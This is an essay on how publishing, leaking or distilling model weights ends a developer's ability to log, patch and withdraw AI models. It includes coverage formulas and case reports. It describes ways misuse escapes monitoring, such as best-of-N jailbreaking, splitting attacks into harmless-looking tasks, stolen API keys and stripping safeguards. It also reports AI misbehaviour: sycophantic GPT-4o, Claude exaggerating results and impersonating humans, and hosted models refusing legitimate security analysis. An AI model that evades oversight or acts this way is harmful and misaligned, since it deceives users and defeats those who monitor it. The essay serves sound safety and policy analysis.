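# How open-weight release, leaks and distillation end a developer's monitoring of AI models

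## What a developer controls in a hosted model, and how that control ends

A company that has trained a large AI model can keep it on computers it controls and let people use it over the internet, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. It can also publish the model's files for anyone to download, as Meta has done with Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek has done with R1. A company that hosts its model can watch what people do with it, correct it and withdraw it, but can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Theft and leaks put copies in other hands without the company's consent, and a rival can train a similar model on the original's outputs without obtaining the original. A developer's ability to monitor, correct or stop the use of capable AI depends on who holds the files and where they run.

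### Weights, prompts and logs

The models are neural networks, large mathematical functions built from layers of simple connected units. During training, software adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the model makes a mistake. Each strength is a number called a weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI risks. Finding good weights for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying them costs almost nothing. DeepSeek's V3 model takes up about 1.3 terabytes, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), so it fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it by training it further.

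Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models open source, though most developers withhold the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and gives users access only through a service. Whoever runs a model for others is its host, which may be the developer, a cloud company or an independent provider.

When someone types a question into a hosted chatbot, the text, or prompt, goes to the host's data centre. Software there may first pass it to a classifier, a smaller model that looks for requests the host forbids. The main model then computes a reply from the prompt and its weights, which stay in the data centre throughout. A second filter may check the reply before it goes back to the user. The host can inspect the account's activity, the prompt and reply, the model's internal computations and any reasoning it writes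 out before answering. If any of these looks dangerous, Bengio and colleagues write, the host can log it, block or alter the output, flag the activity, or shut the system down.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs on its API, the interface through which other companies' programs call its models. The logs may include prompts, responses and classifier results, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. It needs these records because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly altered versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the model's refusals. A filter that judges one request at a time can miss the pattern. Anthropic therefore keeps prompts to its most capable models, and the models' replies, for at least 30 days by default under the rules in its *Covered Models*.

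Some customers cannot accept this, for instance because they handle health or financial records. OpenAI lets approved API customers choose zero data retention, under which it stores neither prompts nor replies after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a compromise in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's stored requests, the customer controls the storage or the encryption key, and OpenAI's staff receive only a signal that names the type of activity. Anthropic is phasing in a similar scheme. In the meantime it allows zero retention to some eligible business customers even on its most capable models, though its real-time filters still run on their traffic. A host can thus screen every request as it passes, but it can later review only the requests it has stored, which excludes those from customers with zero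 retention.

### The three powers

Hosting a model gives its developer three powers, each with its own technical condition. The first is reading usage logs, which requires traffic to pass through the host's servers. A developer could add reporting code to the software it ships with a downloadable model, but the machine's owner can delete that code or take the machine offline.

The second power is patching, which means changing the model for everyone at once. A busy service runs many identical copies on many machines, but one company controls them all and can update them together. It can swap in retrained weights, tighten a filter or rewrite the model's standing instructions overnight, and users get the change whether they want it or not. This power is slightly weaker when a developer still offers older versions. OpenAI's API has listed a GPT-5 dated August 2025 alongside a GPT-5.5 dated April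 2026, and fixing the weights of one does not fix the other.

The third power is withdrawal. A host can block a single account or close a service to everybody, as OpenAI did with its video-generation API on 24 September 2026. But a developer can take a model out of use entirely only if no copy of the weights exists elsewhere. This condition is the most demanding of the three, because a single outside copy defeats a withdrawal, since its holder can make any number of others, whereas logs and patches become less useful only gradually as use moves elsewhere. A party's coverage is the share of the use of capable models over which it holds a given power, and it can differ from one power to the next.

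These powers let a developer watch a hosted AI model more closely than a drug company can watch a medicine on sale. A drug company learns of harm largely from reports that doctors, pharmacists and patients choose to send in, and from follow-up studies that can take years. If it finds a fault, it can change the leaflet or recall the stock, but it cannot alter the tablets people already have. The developer of a hosted model can record each use as it happens and change the product overnight. However, its logs show what users asked and seldom what happened as a result, whereas reports about medicines concern outcomes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, likewise describes closed providers' view of downstream use as narrow. Once the weights are out,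 a model is also harder to withdraw than a medicine, because tablets missed by a recall eventually run out or expire, while copies of a file do not.

### Publication, leaks and distillation

Control ends most plainly when a developer chooses to publish a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues describe release options on a seven-step scale, from models that no outsider can use to models released with all their data and code. At the first four steps, any outside use goes through the host, even when customers train a model further on the host's machines. From the fifth step on, the weights can be downloaded, so outside use no longer has to go through the host. Licence terms do not restore monitoring. Meta's licence restricts what users may do with Llama, which gives Meta a legal claim against those who break the terms but no way of seeing that they have. The developer also can no longer rely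 on the filters that ran beside the model. It can ship them with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who holds the model can trivially disable them.

Bengio and colleagues call open-weight release irreversible because nobody can roll back all the copies of a model once the public can download it. Platforms that store model files for download, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete theirs, which makes the model much harder for casual users to get. A determined user can still find a copy that someone has rehosted or kept on disk. The host of a closed model can also roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it, so products built on the old version may keep its flaws.

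Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI has no comparable way to undo that release.

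A developer cannot recall every copy of an open-weight model, but may still be able to reduce how many people use it. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, accept that nobody can roll back a release, but say that halting downloads can slow the model's spread and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. A developer who acts quickly may therefore draw many ordinary users away from the old model, though probably few of those who misuse it deliberately. Solaiman and colleagues also see permanence as a benefit to users, because a local copy stays the same version and depends on no outside company, whereas a hosted model can change without notice. Still, as Tse and colleagues observe, a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The consequences also cross borders,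 which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats managing the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

When someone with access passes on a model's weights, or an intruder steals them, the technical result is the same as publication, but without the preparation. A developer that intends to publish can leave dangerous material out of the training data or test what the model will do with its safeguards removed, but one that expects to keep the weights private may have relied heavily on filters, which stay on its servers. Thieves would also lack developers' reputational, legal and commercial reasons for care. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. After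 a leak, the developer's own service continues with its logs and patches intact, so the share of the model's use that it monitors can shrink without any sign in its records.

Distillation leaves a model's weights with its developer. Another party collects the answers of one model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on them. When this breaks the teacher's terms of service, it is unauthorised distillation, which developers call adversarial distillation. The teacher's developer keeps all three powers over the teacher, and its logs may contain the exchanges on which the student trained, but it never has any of those powers over the student. Patching the teacher does not change the student, and withdrawing the teacher only prevents further distillation from it.

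Whether anyone can monitor the student model depends on how its maker releases it. If the maker serves it only from its own machines, the maker can log its use, patch it and withdraw it. The teacher's developer has then lost all control, but another company can still monitor the student, using its own definition of misuse and perhaps under another state's law. That remaining monitoring should matter to a government that cares whether anybody could notice an attack in preparation. Central monitoring of the student ends completely only if its weights also spread, through publication or a leak.

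### Who can see what

A developer's control over any particular use of a model therefore depends on whose machine runs the model and who else has the weights. The table shows four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can read the logs | Who can patch | Who can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's service | The developer, apart from content it has agreed not to keep or read | The developer, for all users | The developer, completely, so long as no copy has leaked |
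| Open-weight model on its developer's service | The developer, for its own customers | The developer, on its own service | The developer can close the service but cannot recall downloaded copies |
| Open-weight model on another host | That host | That host, if it chooses | That host, on its own service |
| Copy on the user's own machine | The user | The user | The user |

The first row becomes more complicated when a developer sells a closed model through a cloud company. Amazon's Bedrock service runs other companies' models. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies each provider's software into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts. Anthropic requires human review of the use of Claude Fable 5 and its successors, and on Bedrock, Amazon may carry out that review. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon keeps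 prompts and replies from these models for up to 30 days and does not share them with Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, Bedrock retains no prompts or replies. The weights remain private in both cases, so closed weights are necessary for a developer's full coverage but do not guarantee it.

An open-weight model can look like a closed one to outsiders while it runs on its developer's own service. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access and an API followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could hold all three powers over public use. Afterwards it holds them only over customers who stay on its service, and anyone it blocks can use the same model through another host.

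That other host can see its own traffic as fully as a developer would, if it chooses to keep logs. But someone who spreads hundreds of suspicious requests over several hosts leaves each with only a small sample, so a pattern that would have been visible in one company's logs may not be visible in any of them. The developer, who probably knows the model's weaknesses best, sees none of the requests.

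A model running on the user's own machine may have no outside observer. Solaiman and colleagues describe local copies as hard or impossible to monitor. Cost limits how many people can run the largest models this way. At early 2025 prices, DeepSeek V3 needed eight Nvidia H200 chips at about $32,000 each, or $256,000 before the cost of servers, but a much smaller model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. Users can also rent hardware from a cloud company, which could end the contract but does not run the software that handles the prompts. Ordinary users do not need the skill to strip a model's safeguards themselves because, as Tse and colleagues note, one professional team can do it and publish the result for them to download and run.

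## Reasoning about coverage: what share of use, and for how long

Copies that no company can monitor matter more if people use them heavily, and more still if harmful users prefer them. A developer's power may also come too late to help, because other models catch up. Simple arithmetic can separate these questions, but most of the necessary numbers are missing.

### A formula for coverage

Coverage always refers to one power, one party and one level of ability. The party might be a single company, all developers together, or a government that can give orders to hosts. To calculate coverage, list every model at or above the chosen level of ability, including derivative models, and measure how much people use each one in a given month. Then:

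C = Σ(uₘ × sₘ) / Σuₘ

Here m stands for any one model on the list, and Σ means adding up over the whole list. The quantity uₘ is the amount of use model m gets, counted in requests, for example, or in words processed. The quantity sₘ is the share of that use over which the party holds the power, a number between 0 and 1. The top of the fraction is the use within the party's reach, and the bottom is all use. Each power has its own value of C.

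Coverage can depend heavily on the chosen level of ability. At the level of the newest closed model, closed models may be the only ones that qualify, and developers could withdraw all of them unless a copy had leaked. At a lower level, older open-weight models also qualify. If the level stays fixed, coverage tends to fall as open-weight models reach it.

The figures in the next table are invented. Real figures are hard to collect because, as Tse and colleagues note, decentralised release makes it difficult to track how far open-weight models have spread and how people use them. In the table, the named party is all developers together, each acting on its own models.

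| Where people use the models | Units of use | Developers can read | Developers can patch or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models, ordinary contracts | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Closed models, contracts that bar keeping logs | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Open-weight models on their developers' services | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Open-weight models on other hosts | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Open-weight models on users' own machines | 10 | 0 | 0 |
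| Total | 100 | 55 | 75 |

Developers can read 55% of use and can patch or withdraw the model in 75%. But 15 of those 75 percentage points are use of open-weight models, which customers could run elsewhere if the developer closed its service. Withdrawal would therefore end access to the model for only 60% of use.

Agreements between developers and outside hosts could raise the first figure. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that a specialist model host knows which models it is running, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with it. If every outside host in the example agreed, readable use would rise from 55 to 70 units. The developer still could not read the 10 units on users' own machines.

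### When harmful users move

Suppose that harmful use is spread across the table in the same way as all other use, so developers can read 55% of it. If half of this readable harmful use moves to private machines, developers can read only 27.5% of harmful use, and the share they can patch or withdraw falls from 75% to 47.5%.

The change would barely affect the overall average. If harmful use makes up 1% of all use, the share of use whose logs developers can read falls from 55% to about 54.7%. Average coverage can therefore greatly overstate coverage of the uses that monitoring is meant to catch. Harmful users also have a particular reason to leave a hosted service, since it may refuse them, ban them or report them to the police, while most other customers have little to fear from its logs.

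No one knows how many of them actually move. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of release decisions, lists migration to substitute services among the evidence that cloud and API companies should collect. Moving would not by itself prove bad intent, because safeguards also drive away some defenders. When an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's response team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused requests containing real attack commands. The team finished the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded events, using a copy of GLM 5.2 on its own infrastructure.

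The 27.5% is also the most that developers would notice. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of searching software for security flaws, which both attackers and defenders do, so a host that reads the request may still be unable to tell whether it is harmful. If developers recognised half of the harmful use they could read, they would catch less than 14% of the total.

### How long withdrawal can work

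A harmful user who leaves a closed service may have to accept a weaker model. How much weaker depends on the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to reach the closed model's level. Let L be this lag in months, and let D be the number of months between a closed model's launch and the discovery that it enables some harm.

Suppose a developer discovers a harm D months after releasing a closed model, and an open-weight model matches the closed model's ability L months after that release. If D is less than L, withdrawing the closed model can make the ability unavailable for the remaining L − D months. If D is equal to L or greater, people can already download a model with the same ability, and withdrawal only removes it from one service. According to Commey, the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks. If L is six months, a developer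 that discovers a harm in month two can make the ability unavailable for four months by withdrawing the model. If the developer discovers the harm in month nine, an open-weight model with the same ability has already been available for three months.

Logs help to shorten D, so a developer that can read them is better able to withdraw a model in time. They help most with harms that are visible in the requests themselves, such as attempts to write malicious code. If a harm appears only after months of ordinary use, or only in hospital or police records, D may be longer than L even when the logs are complete.

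D must be shorter than L, but that does not guarantee success. Another company may offer a closed model with the same ability, or someone may have stolen the weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper on the most capable models, notes that theft can happen even before deployment, in which case the thief faces no lag. The gain is also temporary unless open-weight developers hold back their models. The paper recommends that they sometimes do so, just as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the affected company has a patch. Such a delay would lengthen L.

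The value of the extra months depends on what people do with them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says that the effectiveness of society's defences depends on how long after a laboratory tells governments about a dangerous ability that ability spreads to malicious or irresponsible actors. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that if society does not adapt, restricting openness is the main way left to avoid unacceptable harm from open release.

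Commey calculates the chance that defenders will use such a period in time. In the model, selected defenders receive a system privately before its weights go public, and they benefit only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The probability is:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In this formula, μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which adversaries obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the private period in years. Suppose defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (λ = 4). A one-year private period then succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it hardly helps, because the chance cannot exceed one in nine however long the period lasts. These rates are illustrative, and the formula assumes that nobody leaks the private copy.

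### What these formulas leave out

How soon someone gains an ability after the weights are published depends on their money and skill, which a single value of L does not capture. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, but it recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run them. Commey concludes that for anyone without such equipment, being able to download the model is still far from being able to use it. Tse and colleagues likewise expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because altering and serving them takes substantial computing power and expertise. For a poor or unskilled attacker, the practical lag may be much longer than L, unless a commercial host offers the model cheaply or somebody publishes a smaller version.

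Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe potential attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. The formula for C includes none of these. An analyst could account for them by calculating coverage separately for each kind of attacker, and would probably find it high for careless attackers and low for expert ones.

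Old weights can also improve after release. Someone can train them further with methods that did not exist when the developer published them, or connect them to new tools. A model below the chosen level of ability can therefore cross it without a new release, and L turns out shorter than it looked. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the greatest ability a well-resourced group could get from it through further training. This identifies capable models better than testing them only on release day, but a developer still has to guess at future methods.

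Finally, the formula gives every unit of use the same weight. A criminal might need only a few pages of dangerous laboratory instructions, while a company's coding software may produce millions of words a day. Monitoring a high percentage of all words processed may therefore offer little reassurance. Someone worried about catastrophe should replace uₘ, the amount of use, with the harm expected from that use, though nobody has reliable estimates of it.

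### Do a few unmonitored models defeat monitoring of the rest?

One argument is that once a few capable models are unmonitored, monitoring the others is futile. Anyone refused by a hosted service can turn to an unmonitored model, so a world with one such model is nearly as dangerous as a world with a hundred. The model's developer also cannot choose who gets it, since, as Tse and colleagues observe, a single open-weight release reaches ordinary users, skilled programmers, professional teams and well-funded organisations all at once. More surveillance of closed services would then mainly burden honest customers.

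This argument is persuasive for determined, competent attackers whose purpose the unmonitored model can serve, but much weaker for everyone else. Many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) acknowledges. Commey's model therefore separates sophisticated adversaries, who can always strip the safeguards, from opportunists, whom even removable safeguards may deter. Even determined attackers have to use a closed service, or steal its model, if they need the strongest abilities before open-weight models catch up.

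The value of partial monitoring also depends on the type of harm. A host that stops a third of fraud prevents roughly a third of the losses, provided the fraudsters do not resume elsewhere. But a single successful use of an engineered pathogen could be disastrous, so stopping most attempts on hosted services would offer little reassurance if one capable group worked unobserved. The argument that a few unmonitored models undermine monitoring is therefore strongest for rare catastrophes and weakest for common crimes committed by people who take the easiest route.

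### The marginal-risk argument

The opposite argument is that loss of monitoring matters only where it leads to harm that would not otherwise have happened. Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open-weight models as the additional risk to society from deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or with older technologies such as web search. A model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia therefore adds almost no marginal risk, even if nobody can monitor it.

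Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open-weight models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open-weight models increase the risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse with these steps and found that six had incomplete analyses.

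The researchers assessed two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight ones. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but people could train an open-weight image model to depict a particular person and share it with others who had no expertise. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, and victims had already suffered documented harm.

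The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and is no longer safe to rely on. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was comparing open-weight and closed models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to Commey, the institute estimated that one long run at advertised prices would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates exclude skilled labour and access to a real target, and they do not show that criminals have succeeded, but they are enough to show that the rating needs to be reassessed.

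Commey also gives a formula for part of marginal risk, applied to one kind of actor at a time. The ability that release adds after t years is q × e^(−λt), where q is how useful the model is to that actor and λ is the rate at which the actor would have found a substitute anyway. In one invented example, adversaries find substitutes slowly (λ = 0.2) and defenders find them quickly (λ = 1.5). After a year, release still adds 82% of the model's usefulness for adversaries and 22% for defenders. If the rates were swapped, defenders would gain more. Opportunists, who have almost no other way to get such a model, gain nearly its full usefulness in either case.

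OpenAI's researchers applied the marginal comparison to the company's gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that they gave more weight than in earlier releases to the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technology, because they would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. They compared gpt-oss with closed models and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

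In a comparison of this kind, the baseline rises with every release. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds little to what is already available, while the total risk keeps growing, a problem that Bengio and colleagues also raise. If ten releases in a row each increased a risk by 3%, the total increase would be 34%. A developer could account for this growth by comparing its model with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with its latest competitor.

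Some dangers have no usable baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to use historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement to estimate a baseline for a crime such as a cyberattack, meaning the risk without language models. It notes that the comparison applies differently to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, since these have no history without AI. Kapoor and colleagues leave speculative AI takeover out of their analysis and say their method cannot account for risks nobody has yet thought of.

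Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, bases his policy conclusion on marginal risk. He accepts that companies can monitor malicious use of closed models and suspend users, and that these controls measurably lower risk. But he sees little evidence that open-weight models have materially increased the risk of catastrophe, and he would restrict them only on strong evidence of harm that less burdensome measures cannot prevent. Banks, social media platforms and suppliers of dangerous materials can all stop an attack after the attacker has used the model. A month before his article, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warned in *Beyond the Binary* that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. Their argument is stronger on this point. A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about rare events, especially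 while abilities are changing, and misuse on private machines leaves no logs for anyone to examine. This weakens any inference from the lack of reported cases, though it does not by itself justify a ban.

### Facts that would decide between them

Both arguments depend on how well monitoring of closed models works. If hosts stop most harmful users, a closed model is a poor substitute for an unmonitored one, and releasing the weights of an equivalent model adds real risk. If hosts stop few harmful users, release adds less risk because there was less protection to lose. Someone who says hosted monitoring is highly effective cannot also claim that the availability of closed models makes open release harmless.

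*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) offers evidence that hosted protection is imperfect. It cites a demonstration in which further training removed safeguards from both the open-weight Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could train through OpenAI's service. It argues from this that restricting open weights leaves the more basic weakness in place. But OpenAI kept all three powers over the altered GPT-3.5 Turbo, whereas Meta had none over a private copy of Llama 2. How much that difference matters depends on how often hosts catch such attempts.

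A second fact to establish is how long different attackers take to obtain an adequate substitute by any route, including theft. Commey lists this among six unmeasured quantities, along with the number of attackers who would act only if a model were freely available and the harm they would do. If there were many such attackers, the case for keeping models closed would be stronger, even if experts could always get around the restriction. Evidence that most serious attackers already have substitutes would support release, provided that defenders lacked them and would use the model well.

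In Commey's simulations, keeping a model on a controlled service was more often the best policy when opportunistic misuse was assumed to be higher. It was best in 18.3% of the 2,048 combinations of assumed values overall, in 2.5% of those where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% of those where it was in the highest quarter. These percentages reflect the chosen assumptions and are not probabilities, and wider ranges of assumptions gave noticeably different results.

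Defense needs measuring too. Commey's list includes how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how often a host's safeguards block legitimate security work, as they did at Hugging Face. If refusals are frequent and exceptions are slow to be granted, the case for giving defenders their own copies of the model is stronger, though a host or government could supply these without publishing the weights.

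Where harmful users move may be the hardest fact to establish, because a host can count the accounts it bans but cannot see what their owners do next. Evidence would have to come from police investigations, victims and other hosts that recognise the same behaviour. Even those sources would miss people who ran models on private machines from the start.

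## Case reports from hosted services: what logs, patches and withdrawal achieved

Most of what the public knows about misuse of hosted models comes from the companies that host them. These companies draw on their own logs, so their reports contain details that nobody else could supply and outsiders can seldom check. Patches and withdrawals are easier to verify because customers notice when a model changes or disappears.

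### An espionage campaign in the logs

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days the company worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

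The attacks were hard to spot from single requests because the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the system made several requests per second, faster than a person could type. From the same records, the company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work while people approved the main steps. It also found that Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work.

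Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the group worked before detection. The bans could not undo all the damage, because closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, and Anthropic found signs that the group had already handed its access to other teams. The company names no victims, does not give its evidence for attributing the campaign to China, and acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude.

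If the same group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, each victim would still have had its own network records, but no company would have had a record connecting the 30 targets or an account to ban.

### Research on viruses and toxins

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include espionage, fraud, weapons software and unauthorised distillation of Claude. Five cases concern biological research that could support either medicine or weapons. Anthropic withholds the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of the researchers meant harm.

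The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that might help vaccine research or might make the virus more dangerous. Because the work was to take place at a military research institute, staff investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The block withheld the answer but would not have revealed the platform without the investigation.

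In the same month, Anthropic discovered that a researcher had sent Claude thousands of messages over several weeks to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models available. Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical. It has an interest in that conclusion, but it was able to read the messages before reaching it.

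The filters did less in the other three cases. A reseller's account passed on tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen customers within days. One customer had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters let it through because it proposed weakening a virus. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins largely without interruption. Anthropic says this was intended, because it designed the filters to keep novices from making known weapons and these were new compounds. It banned both researchers in May for evading its regional restrictions, not for their biology work.

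One of them had also asked Claude to help write quarterly progress reports for a national research programme, and to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague. The logs contained this instruction, which a reader of the finished reports would never have seen. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm as well as benefit.

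Anthropic had the text of many of these exchanges but could not establish their purpose from the science alone, so reading them was not enough to recognise harmful use. It concludes that providers need to know who their users are, and that the safest way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for vetted users.

### What happened after the bans

Hosts usually lose track of people they ban, though the chikungunya case is a partial exception. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator returned within days. Within weeks, according to Anthropic, the operator was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through other companies whose contracts barred logging. The virus research also continued, and Claude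 helped edit its results.

The operator also changed the platform so that biology questions went to more permissive models. Anthropic knows this because the operator used Claude to write much of the code, presenting the task as a fix for excessive refusals. If the operator had stopped using Claude altogether, these records would not exist. Anthropic describes an earlier fallback as a competitor's model but does not name the replacement models, so readers cannot tell whether the questions went to another company that keeps logs or to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The case shows that at least one serious user moved sensitive work elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how many others do.

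Bans also cannot take back what people have already built. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, splitting the work across sessions to hide its purpose. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have historically uncovered such programmes by piecing together evidence from recovered hardware and public sources. In this case, Anthropic could read about the failure in the group's own messages to Claude. But before Anthropic banned it, the group had built simulation tools that ran offline without Claude.

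The account named in a log can also belong to someone other than the attacker. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and research institutes for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers to the service. A criminal group used another stolen key for roughly three weeks. The keys belonged to Anthropic's customers, so a host that looked only at account names would have attributed the attacks to the victims of the theft.

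A company in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude impersonated human users. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personalities talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude's instructions resembled those of a lawful role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed that customers were paying to talk to machines they believed were human. An investigator had to look across many accounts to see the fraud.

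### The GPT-4o reversal, day by day

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), except 29 April, which comes from The Decoder (2025), a technology news site.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout |
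| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff watch early use and feedback, and by Sunday conclude that something is wrong. Late that night they change the model's standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the previous version back; paying users are due to get it later in the day |
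| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed account of the failure |

The first correction arrived about three days after the rollout began, and the full reversal took about two more days. OpenAI first rewrote the model's standing instructions, which was quick but left the faulty weights in place. It then replaced the model, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

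OpenAI might have prevented the episode. Some of its expert testers said before launch that the model felt slightly off, but automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had no pre-launch test for flattery. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. Data from the hosted service therefore probably helped cause the fault as well as reveal it.

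Central control had also spread the fault, because users received the update without asking for it. OpenAI had not announced it beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. A person running a downloaded model would have kept the old version. In its account, OpenAI does not estimate how many people the flattering model harmed, or give figures to support its statement that the Sunday-night change removed much of the negative impact. Restoring the old model also did not help people who had already acted on bad advice.

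### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which it offered only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

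Researchers at Amazon had prompted the decision by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that Amazon engineers gave their findings to the Commerce Department on 12 June, the day of the order. The government's letter to Anthropic did not specify the security concern, so the public explanation comes largely from Anthropic.

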